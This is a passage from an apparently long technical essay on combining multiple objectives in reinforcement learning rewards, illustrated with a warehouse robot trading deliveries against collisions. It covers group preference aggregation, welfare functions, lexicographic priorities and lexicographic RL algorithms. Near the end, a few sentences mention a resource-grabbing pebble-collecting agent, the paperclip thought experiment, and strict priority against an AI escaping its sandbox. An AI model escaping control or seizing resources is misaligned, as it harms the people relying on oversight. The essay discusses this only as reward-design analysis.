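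This is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean for ratios, but it doesn't show that the two people should have equal influence. The geometric mean can also lead to an option that nobody prefers. Forman and Peniwati give an example with three people, three equally important criteria and two options, A and B. On the first criterion, two people prefer B by 2 to 1 and the third prefers A by 99 to 1, so the geometric mean favours A by 2.9 to 1. The second criterion has the same pattern, but a different person is the outlier. On the third, all three people prefer B by 9 to 1. Each person prefers B overall, but combining their judgments criterion by criterion makes A the winner.

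Averaging each person's final scores instead avoids this. Forman and Peniwati recommend doing so when people have different values and are acting for themselves. When people put their own preferences aside for the organisation, they recommend pooling the judgments, and consider the unanimous preference for B irrelevant. *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) similarly reports a recommendation to pool judgments when experts have agreed on a common framework beforehand. The operations manager and the safety officer could fit either description, so they should decide which one applies before anyone calculates a result.

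The group may also want some members to count for more. Saaty (2012), in *Getting Priorities from a Crowd*, raises each person's priorities to a power that reflects their expertise, then multiplies the results together. In the warehouse, equal shares select Brisk, but giving the safety officer a 51% share is enough to select Cautious. Saaty had earlier suggested deriving the shares from factors such as experience, past performance and persuasive ability. Forman and Peniwati ask who would judge these factors. If the members judge one another, the group needs another set of weights to combine those judgments.

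### Keeping the disagreement in view

A designer can also preserve stakeholders' different views instead of averaging them. Danielson and Ekenberg describe a group decision tool, developed for infrastructure policy in Swedish municipalities, that works with rankings and imprecise statements. In Upplands Väsby, north of Stockholm, researchers used a questionnaire and similar methods to find out which planning actions stakeholders disagreed about and which they viewed similarly.

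For the robot, this means keeping every K from 200 to 50,000. Only Brisk and Cautious are ever the best policy in that range, so the two stakeholders can rule out the other three, at least if they accept a weighted sum. To choose between Brisk and Cautious, they only need to agree on whether avoiding a collision is worth more or less than 3,333 deliveries, not on an exact K. They still disagree about this, but it's a much easier question to discuss than whether safety deserves the label "extreme".

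### Welfare functions

Instead of combining weights, a designer can give each stakeholder a separate reward and judge a policy by the returns it produces for all of them. A welfare function turns these returns into one number. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study a family called generalised p-means. For N stakeholders with returns x₁ to x_N, the welfare is

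$$W_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With exponent p = 1, the power mean of the stakeholders' returns is their ordinary average, called utilitarian welfare. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, called Nash welfare, and as p approaches minus infinity it becomes the lowest return, called egalitarian welfare. The lower p is, the more the worst-off stakeholders count.

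Suppose policy X gives two stakeholders returns of 10 and 1, policy Y gives 6 and 3, and policy Z gives 4 and 4. X has the highest utilitarian welfare, Y has the highest Nash welfare, and Z has the highest egalitarian welfare.

Most of these functions also make training harder, because they don't reduce to a single reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a reinforcement learning counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem, which helps show when a single reward isn't enough. The egalitarian rule reduces to a single reward if the same stakeholder has the lowest return under every policy, since only that stakeholder's reward then matters. When a function doesn't reduce to a single reward, designers generally need specialised algorithms.

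Welfare functions also require returns that are comparable across stakeholders. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's reward leaves that person's favourite policy unchanged but can change which policy has the highest total. A natural fix is to rescale each person's returns so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. In the robot example, Brisk then totals 1.91 across the two stakeholders and Cautious totals 1.68. But if management rules out Fast, which neither stakeholder wanted, Brisk becomes the officer's worst policy. Its total drops to 1.00, and Cautious wins with 1.68.

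Alamdari and colleagues have people vote on policies, using only the order in which each person's reward ranks the policies. Because the number of possible policies is enormous, they measure how high someone ranks a policy by the share of all possible policies that person likes less. One of their rules lets any given percentage of the people veto the same percentage of the policies. Another, quantile fairness, aims for a policy that ranks reasonably high for everyone. It did especially well on fairness in their experiments.

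When the options are only the robot's five policies, the operations manager ranks Brisk first and Cautious fourth, while the safety officer ranks Cautious first and Brisk fourth. Both rank Steady third. A rule that selects the policy whose worse rank is highest would pick Steady, which no weighted sum can select. A Borda count ties Brisk and Cautious, but Brisk wins if the designers remove Parked, and Cautious wins if they remove Fast. Voting on policies avoids comparing strengths of preference, but the result can again depend on which options are listed.

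### Small portfolios of policies

Stakeholders who can't agree on a welfare function can consider a few policies that cover the main possibilities. Kim and colleagues call such a set an α-approximate portfolio if, for every p up to 1, at least one of its policies achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible welfare. With α = 0.9, some policy in the portfolio reaches at least 90% of the best possible welfare, whichever p the stakeholders later choose.

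The algorithm starts at a very low p and finds the best policy there. It then searches for a higher p up to which that policy is still guaranteed to be good enough, finds the best policy at the new value, and repeats until p reaches 1. Up to a constant factor, the portfolio contains at most

$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln (1/\alpha)}$$

policies, where κ is the ratio between the upper and lower bounds on the rewards. This limit doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders. Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about ten times larger.

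Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems: sharing aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a disaster, choosing who in an Indian health programme gets a call from a health worker, and dividing a taxi's time among four routes. The table shows the lowest share of the best achievable welfare they found at any p.

| Problem | Policies in the portfolio | Portfolio | Same number of random policies | Times the algorithm had to find a best policy |
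|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 4 | 99.8% | 60.9% | 43 |
| Health calls | 2 | 98.2% | 54.5% | 7 |
| Taxi | 10 | 99% | 60% | 144 |

A version that uses less computation, finding one best policy for each place in the portfolio, reached 92.1% with four policies for disaster aid and 92% with ten for the taxi. In all three problems, the algorithms chose from a fixed set of trained policies, so finding the best one was quick. Training a new policy 144 times would take far more computation.

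The guarantee also requires every reward to be positive, so it doesn't cover a robot with collision penalties. Adding a constant to everyone's returns would make them positive but could change the result. If both stakeholders in the earlier example get 10 extra points under every policy, Nash welfare selects X instead of Y.

In the health programme, a portfolio of three policies lets staff see how each would affect people of different ages and levels of education. The experiments measured how well the portfolios covered the possible values of p, but didn't test whether having a portfolio would make it easier for staff to agree.

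### Language models that write rewards for several groups

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) used the same health programme to study requests such as "prioritise older people and people with low incomes". In an earlier system, a language model wrote candidate rewards and chose between them. The model sometimes strongly favoured one group, or chose a reward when another candidate was better for both groups.

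Verma and colleagues have the language model write 20 candidates. A separate program then simulates each candidate, scores the result for each group and picks a winner using a welfare function that the user selects. The researchers also asked both systems to avoid shifting benefits among groups that the request didn't mention. With this instruction, the earlier system's combined gain for the prioritised groups fell from 6.8% to slightly below zero. The new system's gain rose from 13.1% to 15.4%, and its measure of unintended shifts fell from 0.316 to 0.099.

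These results support choosing a reward in a separate step from writing it. They don't show how the system handles a real dispute, because the researchers wrote the requests themselves and partly simulated the effects of the calls. Verma and colleagues leave requests from different users to future work. Their method also allows an importance score for each request, which the user has to supply.

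## Strict priority, and whether a very large weight can imitate it

The safety officer who valued a collision at 50,000 deliveries could instead have said that no number of deliveries is worth a collision. That is a strict priority, and it gives the designer no exchange rate to put into a weighted sum. Designers often respond by giving safety a very large weight and hoping that the robot behaves as if the priority were strict. Whether this works depends on how small the differences in safety can be and on how much chance is involved.

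### Lexicographic order

Mathematicians call a strict priority a lexicographic order because it works like a dictionary. The first letter decides which word comes first, and the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. For two lists of values u and v, with the most important objective first and higher values better,

$$u >_{\text{lex}} v \quad \text{if} \quad u_1 = v_1,\ \dots,\ u_{k-1} = v_{k-1} \ \text{ and } \ u_k > v_k \ \text{ for some } k$$

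For the robot, the first value is minus the number of collisions and the second is the number of deliveries. Parked has the values (0, 0) and Cautious has (−0.001, 60). Since 0 is greater than −0.001, Parked ranks higher, regardless of the 60 deliveries. The full order from best to worst is Parked, Cautious, Steady, Brisk, Fast. Deliveries would matter only if a second policy also had no collisions. For example, a policy that moved goods along a fenced lane with no risk of collision would rank above Parked even if it made only one delivery per shift.

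Exact ties are rare when an objective is measured on a continuous scale, so a strict order usually compares options on the first objective alone. In *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) study programs that find a robot's path by trying random movements. They treat path costs within a chosen tolerance as equal, which gives the lower objectives some influence. Someone has to choose that tolerance, which determines how much of the first objective the robot may give up.

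Estimation errors cause a similar problem. Suppose two policies both average one collision per thousand shifts, and a designer simulates each for a thousand shifts. Their collision counts will differ by chance about 69% of the time. When the counts differ, a designer who applies the strict order will choose the luckier policy, even if the other one makes twice as many deliveries.

### Why one number isn't enough

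A weighted sum gives every option a single number, but no assignment of single numbers can represent a strict priority order over continuous measurements. Razzaq and colleagues state this as a theorem, and a standard argument shows why it holds.

No single score can represent strict priority for avoiding collisions if every collision rate between 0 and 1 is possible, with either 0 or 100 deliveries. At each rate, 100 deliveries must score higher than none, so the two scores mark the ends of an interval on the number line. These intervals can't overlap, because both options at a lower collision rate must score above both options at a higher one. Every interval contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each collision rate would have a fraction of its own. But all the fractions can be put in a numbered list, and all the collision rates between 0 and 1 can't, so there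 are too few fractions.

The problem also shows up in the theory of choice under uncertainty. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons must be transitive. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which one the person prefers. The fourth axiom is continuity. If p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then there must be a probability α at which the person is indifferent:

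$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \approx q$$

Preferences follow all four axioms exactly when some assignment of one number to each outcome, averaged by probability, reproduces them.

In the warehouse, let p be a shift with 100 deliveries, q a shift with 90, and r a shift with a collision and no deliveries. The manager who counts a collision as equal to losing 600 deliveries values these shifts at 100, 90 and −600. She is indifferent between q and a gamble on p and r when the chance of r is 1 in 70. Continuity requires that some such chance exist, but there is none for a manager who gives strict priority to avoiding collisions. She prefers q if the gamble carries any chance of a collision, however small, and prefers the gamble only when that chance is zero.

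Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, turn this attitude into an axiom called Safety First. They pick out one critically unsafe outcome, o†, and require that for all safe lotteries p and q and every ε > 0,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \prec q$$

where ≺ means "is worse than". Under this axiom, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster makes the best safe lottery worse than the worst one.

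### Rewards with more than one number

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved a theorem about preferences that need not satisfy continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues restate it, preferences follow the other three axioms exactly when each outcome can be given a list of numbers, with the lists averaged by probability and the averages compared lexicographically, so that a later number matters only when all the earlier ones tie. If continuity also holds, one number per outcome is enough. So anyone who follows the other three axioms has either preferences that a single number can represent or a strict order of priorities.

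Different lists can produce the same ranking. The second number counts only when the first numbers tie, so adding any multiple of the first number to the second leaves every comparison unchanged. For example, the designers could replace "deliveries" with "deliveries minus 500 times collisions" and the robot's policies would stay in the same order. An exchange rate between safety and speed therefore has no meaning within a strict order.

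Hausner's theorem covers final outcomes, whereas a reinforcement learning agent collects its reward step by step. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem by adding an axiom called memorylessness. Under this axiom, what has already happened doesn't affect which future the agent should prefer, unless it has made the future irrelevant by ending the episode. The value of an event e followed by a sequence of events τ is then

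$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\, u(\tau)$$

This looks like an ordinary discounted return, except that the reward r is a list and the discount factor is a matrix Γ. The matrix has zeros above its diagonal, so a lower-priority objective can't affect the value of a higher-priority one.

If the only strict priority is to avoid the unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough: first, minus the probability that the episode becomes unsafe, and second, the expected reward, with unsafe episodes counted as zero. In one illustration, an agent moves between a few connected locations, and leaving some of them carries a 10% risk of disaster. From one starting point, the agent gives up a large reward because the way to it is riskier than the alternative. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it heads for the reward.

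Shakerinava and colleagues call this model a lexicographic Markov decision process. They prove that, as with ordinary rewards, every finite one has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Their proof requires every objective to be discounted, so it doesn't cover the two-number version above, which leaves the probability of disaster undiscounted.

### When a large weight is enough

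With a fixed list of policies, a large enough weight does reproduce the strict order. The safer of two policies scores higher once K exceeds the value at which they tie, which is the other policy's extra deliveries divided by its extra collisions. For every pair of policies, this ratio is at most the largest possible gain in deliveries divided by the smallest nonzero difference in collisions. For the robot, it is therefore enough that

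$$K > \frac{100}{0.001} = 100{,}000$$

The weighted sum puts all five policies in the strict order once the weight exceeds 60,000. This threshold is lower than the bound of 100,000 because the two policies with the smallest difference in collisions, Parked and Cautious, are only 60 deliveries apart. A designer can calculate the bound without knowing the whole table, but still needs to know the smallest difference in collisions, which is hard to guess before training.

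The calculation is easiest when every objective is a whole number. If three costs each run from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 combine them into a three-digit number, and comparing two such numbers is the same as comparing their digits from left to right. More generally, Razzaq and colleagues show that if no cost exceeds M, the weights should be powers of M + 1.

This rule can badly mislead the warehouse designers. The number of collisions in a shift is a whole number, and the number of missed deliveries runs from 0 to 100, so the rule gives K = 101. At that weight, every shift without a collision scores higher than every shift with one. But training maximises the average score over many shifts, and the policy with the highest average is Fast, which has the most collisions. Fast averages 89.9, against 89.0 for Brisk. The rule fails here because average collision rates aren't whole numbers.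 Fast has only 0.09 more collisions per shift than Brisk, and 101 times 0.09 is less than the ten extra deliveries Fast makes.

For a finite Markov decision process, a large enough weight can imitate strict priority even when the objectives are averages. Planning in such a process can be written as a linear program, which has a finite number of corner points, at least one of them optimal. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) describes it as well known that optimizing a linear program's objectives in strict order gives the same solutions as optimizing a weighted sum whose weights are powers of a sufficiently large number. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calculates such a number for one family of these programs, making it large enough that lower-priority objectives can't reverse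 the order a higher-priority one gives to any two corners.

Such weights may be too large to use. With five objectives and a ratio of 100,000 between neighbouring weights, the top weight is 10²⁰ times the bottom one. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so adding the lowest objective to a total of that size would leave the total unchanged.

### Differences that can be arbitrarily small

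The bound fails when there is no smallest difference to divide by. Suppose the designers can set the robot's speed s anywhere from 0 to 1, and that it then makes 100s deliveries and has 0.1s² collisions per shift. The score is

$$100s - 0.1Ks^2$$

For any K above 500, the best speed is 500/K. At K = 60,000, the robot makes 0.83 deliveries per shift, and at K = 1,000,000 it makes one every twenty shifts. A strict priority would keep the robot parked, but no finite weight does. As the robot slows down, its collisions fall faster than its deliveries, so at a low enough speed, going slightly faster always gains more reward from deliveries than it loses from collisions.

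A robot that makes one delivery every twenty shifts is effectively parked, so here a large weight closely imitates the strict order but never matches it. If collisions were proportional to speed s, at 0.1s per shift, any K above 1,000 would park the robot completely. A continuous range of policies therefore doesn't by itself rule out a large weight. Whether one works depends on how quickly the risk falls as the robot gets close to the safest policy.

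Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, found a similar split in controllers for automated driving. These controllers make a new three-second plan ten times a second and carry out only the start of each one. They follow a ranked rulebook, with safety first, then legal rules, comfort and performance. Solving for each level in turn enforces this strict order exactly but takes four calculations per plan, so engineers often use a single weighted sum with steeply falling weights, such as 100 to 10 to 1.

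The form of the penalty determines whether a weighted sum can match the strict order. Suppose a car gains one point for each unit of speed above the limit. If the penalty is w times the excess, any w above 1 removes the incentive to speed. If the penalty is w times the square of the excess, the car scores highest at an excess of 1/(2w), so a weight of 1,000 still leaves it 0.0005 units over the limit. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, and Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that in such cases no finite weight matches the strict order exactly.

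They also found that a strict order doesn't always need steeply rising weights. One of their examples maximises 2x + y under a top rule that limits x + y to 8 and a lower rule that limits x to 3. Any two weights above 1, even equal ones, give the right answer. Both rules can be met at once, so each weight only has to exceed the gain from breaking its rule.

In nine of eleven classes of simulated driving scenario, Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated nearly equal weights for the three levels. Where the situation put limits on the weights, comfort rules needed a weight of at least about 89. Weights in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1 gave them only 10, which left enough distance between safety and comfort but too little between comfort and performance. No single set of weights was valid at every sampled moment of a drive, and a set that was valid at one moment was typically invalid by the next. They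 therefore propose using the weighted sum with a monitor and switching to the exact calculation when something changes, though the monitor caught only some of the failures in their tests.

Small differences also cause trouble in language-model training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains models that search for information before answering a question. The reward is a score from 0 to 1 for the answer, plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding the right material. A completely correct answer therefore always earns more than a completely wrong one, but an answer that scores 0.8 with no bonus earns less than one that scores 0.6 with the full bonus (0.80 versus 0.85). To help choose the bonus size, the researchers measured how often different sizes would reverse the order of two answers, using 2,617 pairs with unequal scores.

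### Rewarding the rules a car keeps

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem of small differences by making the strict order depend only on which rules a car keeps, not on how far it is from breaking them. With N rules there are only 2ᴺ combinations of kept and broken rules, so assigning each combination a single number can represent their order.

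Each rule i has a margin ρᵢ, which is positive when the car keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. The reward for a planned path is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( a^{N-i+1}\, \text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{1}{N}\rho_i \right)$$

where step(ρᵢ) is 1 if the margin is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The number a must be greater than 2, and the margins must lie between −a/2 and a/2. Veer and colleagues use a = 2.01 in their experiments. With three rules, the first is then worth 8.12 points, the second 4.04 and the third 2.01. The table leaves out the margins.

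| Rules the car keeps | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 14.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 12.16 |
| 1 and 3 | 10.13 |
| 1 only | 8.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 6.05 |
| 2 only | 4.04 |
| 3 only | 2.01 |
| None | 0 |

To see why the order is always right, take two paths and find the most important rule on which they differ. The path that keeps this rule gains a power of a, say aᵐ. The most the other path can gain from all the less important rules together is

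$$a + a^2 + \dots + a^{m-1} = \frac{a(a^{m-1}-1)}{a-1} < a^m - a$$

The inequality holds because a − 1 is greater than 1, so the path that keeps the more important rule is ahead by more than a. The average margins of two paths can differ by at most a, so they can't overcome that lead and only break ties between paths that keep the same rules.

In simulation, a car with six ranked rules approached a stationary vehicle. When it was going too fast to stop and another car blocked the next lane, it crossed the solid line and passed on the shoulder. When it was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped, which broke only the minimum-speed rule. Computing each plan took about a tenth of a second, and the designers didn't have to adjust any weights between scenarios.

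The guarantee can fail in practice because the planner replaces each step with a smooth curve to make the reward easier to optimise. A path that barely keeps a rule then gets only slightly more credit than one that barely breaks it, so a clear success on the second rule can outweigh a narrow success on the first.

### The same reward under chance

Veer and colleagues assume that the planner knows how other vehicles will move, and leave uncertainty to future work. Their theorem therefore applies to single paths with known outcomes. Reinforcement learning usually maximises expected reward, which can fail to preserve the priority order. The calculation below follows from their formula, but they do not report it.

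Take two rules, a = 2.01 and margins close to zero. Keeping the first rule earns 4.04 points and keeping the second earns 2.01. One option keeps the first rule for certain and breaks the second, so it scores 4.04. Another keeps the second rule for certain but breaks the first with probability p. Its expected reward is

$$2.01 + (1-p) \times 4.04$$

The second option scores higher whenever

$$p < \frac{2.01}{4.04} \approx 0.4975$$

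A planner that maximises this reward would therefore accept almost a 50% chance of a collision to guarantee that it stays in its lane, even though the reward ranks every path without a collision above every path with one. This chance can be even higher with more rules. In a six-rule hierarchy, if avoiding a collision for certain means breaking the other five rules, the planner would accept up to a 96% chance of a collision to keep them.

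With two rules, the planner will accept up to a 1/a chance of breaking the first to be sure of keeping the second, so a larger a reduces the accepted risk. At a = 1,000,000, the limit is one in a million. The accepted risk never reaches zero, and with six rules and the same a, the top weight would be 10³⁶.

To keep a strict order under uncertainty, a designer has to compare the probabilities of breaking the first rule before adding anything up, as in the two-number reward of Shakerinava and colleagues. This requires a different learning algorithm from one that maximises a single sum.

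### The dispute over scalar reward

In 2021, researchers disagreed about how much a scalar reward, which is a single number, can represent. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising such a reward could produce intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language and social skills. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise.

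Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that lists of rewards are more general than scalar rewards. A scalar is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles scalars, but a method for scalars can't represent a strict order. They also argued that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, and can report which trade-off it made. If it meets an unfamiliar trade-off, such as one caused by a parrot loose in an automated factory, it can hand the decision to a person or shut down safely.

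Vamplew and colleagues' strongest objection concerned safety. To illustrate how much intelligence a simple reward might produce, Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects and eventually develops new technologies or builds a corporation to get more. Vamplew and colleagues thought this resembled the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources. They acknowledged that having several objectives wouldn't guarantee control over a system more capable than people. A list of rewards also gives little protection against harms that nobody thought to include.

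Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The older one, known as the reward hypothesis, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of lecture slides, credits it to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish it from their own claim, which is about the abilities that emerge when an agent pursues some reward. A strict priority is a counterexample to the reward hypothesis but not to their claim, because an agent could become intelligent by maximising a reward that fails to capture what its stakeholders want. The reward hypothesis is more relevant to a designer who has to turn a stakeholder's statement into a reward.

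### Whether anyone's priority is strict

The counterexample matters in practice only if people have strict priorities. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that cases in which objectives can't be traded off "may be less common in practice". Vamplew and colleagues use strict priorities to show the limits of scalar reward, but for a self-driving car they ask for a reasonable trade-off between travel time, energy and expected harm. A car that gave strict priority to avoiding harm would never drive if staying parked were the safest option.

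Similarly, a warehouse manager who sends the robot out under the Cautious policy accepts one collision per thousand shifts in return for 60 deliveries per shift, even if she says that nothing comes before safety. If her choices fit a weighted sum at all, her K is at most 60,000.

Strict priority is more plausible when ties are common. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of an agent that should reach a goal first and save time second. If several routes are certain to reach the goal, it makes sense to take the quickest. But if one route succeeds 99.99% of the time and another 99.98%, an agent with strict priorities would choose the first even if it took a year longer. They also suggest strict priorities for AI control, such as keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment it isn't supposed to leave. The case for strictness is stronger there, because an escape might do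 more harm than any amount of useful work could offset. But if every policy has a slightly different chance of escape, the system would choose its policy on that chance alone and ignore the useful work.

A manager might also insist on strict priority because she expects an engineer to choose K too low, or to change the units without adjusting the weight. This is a good reason to keep safety out of a weighted sum, but it doesn't mean she would refuse every trade.

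Or she may be thinking of actions rather than risks. A robot with reliable sensors can follow the rule "Never drive into an aisle with a person in it" nearly all the time and still do its job. She can treat this rule as absolute and still accept a small risk that someone steps out from behind a shelf. If a designer turned her rule into a strict priority on minimizing expected collisions, the robot would stay parked, which she didn't ask for.

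The designer can find out by asking whether she would let the robot make 60 deliveries per shift if it hit something once in a million shifts. If she says no, she may want a strict priority. If she says yes, she has an exchange rate, which is at most 60 million deliveries per collision.

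## Learning with an order, a threshold or a limit instead of one sum

A warehouse manager who can't say how many deliveries a collision is worth may still say that safety comes first, or that one collision in 200 shifts is acceptable. Some learning algorithms use such a statement directly, without anyone converting it into a weight before training. There is usually still an exchange rate between deliveries and collisions, either implied by a tolerance the designer sets or calculated during training.

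### Maximising the objectives in order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms that maximise the first objective, then the second among the policies that do best on the first, and so on. Their simplest algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each objective, Qᵢ(s, a), which is the return on objective i that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. For the robot, it would choose an action as follows:

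1. List the actions available in the current state.
2. Keep those whose safety estimate is within a small tolerance τ of the best.
3. Of these, keep those whose speed estimate is within τ of the best one left.
4. Do the same for energy, then pick at random from what remains.

The agent also takes random actions to explore, less and less often. After each step, it updates its estimates:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big)$$

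Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and Aᵢ(s′) contains only the actions that pass the comparison on every higher-priority objective. Without this restriction, the speed estimate could include the value of fast moves that the safety comparison later rules out.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a policy that follows the strict order, under several conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. Either every discount factor is below 1 or every policy eventually ends the episode. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable speed. Finally, the tolerance must be positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. (Read literally, this last condition excludes exact ties, which can't be the intention, since the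 second objective only matters when actions tie on the first.)

A designer generally can't know the smallest gap in advance. For any other tolerance τ, Skalse and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ). At a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is 100 times the tolerance, so a tolerance of 0.001 collisions at each decision could add up to a discounted total of 0.1 collisions.

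Designers can also deliberately choose a larger tolerance, called slack. With slack ε on safety, every policy within ε of the best achievable safety counts as tied, and the fastest of them wins. For the robot, the best achievable level is zero collisions. With no slack, the robot stays parked. Cautious wins with a slack of 0.001, Steady with 0.005, and Brisk with 0.01. The order is "safety first" in all four cases, so only the slack changes the result.

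For larger problems, Skalse and colleagues adjust a neural network's policy directly. Training improves safety first and then, more slowly, improves speed while keeping safety within a small tolerance of the level it reached. Each update still follows a weighted sum of the objectives, but the algorithm sets the weights and keeps changing them.

### Safety experiments with ordered objectives

Skalse and colleagues compared their ordered algorithms with three that maximise a reward under constraints, running each ten times in three simulated tasks. In one, an agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a penalty if the cart leaves a safe zone. All the ordered algorithms learned quite safe policies, and the one based on deep Q-learning earned the most reward of any safe method.

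Another test used a grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moves the agent on one step in ten. The same deep Q-learning version was the safest method there but earned no reward, much like the parked robot. The two versions that adjust the policy directly were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward than either.

In the last task, driving through a busy junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acts at random, though they all got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve its first objective still improves its second. A stakeholder who put safety first would probably disagree, since the car learned to complete its trips without learning to avoid crashes. The algorithms also guarantee safety only in the final policy, not during training.

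Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, handle continuous actions, such as the joint movements of a robot arm. Their algorithm learns the top objective alone, then allows only those actions whose value is within a slack ε of the best in each state. It learns the next objective using only the allowed actions. With n objectives, the combined value of an action is

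$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \ln c_i(s,a) + Q_n(s,a)$$

where cᵢ is 1 if objective i allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 is minus infinity, an allowed action keeps its ordinary value on the last objective and a forbidden one can never win. This is a single number, but it relies on an infinite penalty, which no finite weight provides. Rietz and colleagues prove convergence when the set of allowed actions is finite.

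In a test of the method, an agent had to reach a goal without touching an arch-shaped obstacle. Combining what the agent had learned separately about each task, without further training, produced no collisions, but the agent sometimes got stuck inside the arch. After further training on the data it had already collected, it found its way out and around. It had no collisions while learning to reach the goal, which none of the comparison methods managed. Some of those methods reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle.

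In a second test, a simulated arm stayed out of a forbidden volume, whereas a method that added the two values moved the arm straight through it. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that a designer has to set the slack by hand, on the scale of the estimated values, and that a good setting can be hard to find. They suggest looking at a few important states and choosing a slack that excludes unwanted actions.

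### Counting safety only up to a required level

A threshold is a level beyond which further improvement no longer takes priority. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, compare policies in order of priority, but replace each value Vᵢ except the last with

$$\min(V_i, t_i)$$

where tᵢ is the threshold. Suppose the warehouse requires at most 0.005 collisions per shift. Parked, Cautious and Steady all meet the requirement, so they tie on safety, and Steady wins with 70 deliveries. If Brisk and Fast were the only policies available, neither would meet it, and Brisk would win because it comes closer.

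A threshold is a fixed level, whereas slack is an allowed distance from the best achievable level. Tercan and Prabhu's examples are a traveller who has to arrive within 30 minutes and one who accepts a trip 20% slower than the fastest possible. For the robot the two are the same, because the best achievable level is zero. But if forklifts hit even a parked robot in three of every thousand shifts, a slack of 0.005 would allow 0.008 collisions per shift, while a threshold of 0.005 would still allow only 0.005.

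People can readily state a required level, but standard algorithms have trouble learning from one. Many of them rely on the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

The equation covers only what happens from the current state onward, so a threshold causes the same difficulty as the cap of 70 deliveries per shift.

Suppose the robot must keep its collision risk on a trip to at most 0.005, and the first aisle carries an unavoidable risk of 0.003. At the end of the aisle it can take a shortcut with another 0.003 of risk or a detour with none. The shortcut would bring the total to 0.006, which is over the limit, but an algorithm that counts only future risk takes it because the remaining risk is only 0.003. The right choice depends on the risk already taken, which isn't part of the robot's state. Tercan and Prabhu note that Vamplew and colleagues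 had already shown this kind of failure for thresholded Q-learning, the usual algorithm for such problems.

They also found a new failure, which arises when the top objective is to reach a goal and a lower one concerns the route. In their maze, the agent earns a reward only at the goal and loses points for stepping on bad tiles. Suppose the reward and the threshold are both 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Three moves from the goal, even the best action is worth only 0.81, which is below the threshold, so the agent considers only reaching the goal and walks over the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action is worth 1, since the agent can always reach the goal later. Every action then meets the threshold, and the agent can avoid all the bad tiles by never going to the goal.

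Lowering the threshold to 0.8 doesn't solve the problem. Next to the goal, an action that wastes a move is still worth 0.9, so it passes. The agent is then in the same position and can waste another move. Tercan and Prabhu conclude that no threshold or slack that is the same in every state can guarantee that the agent reaches the goal.

### Changing the policy without harming higher priorities

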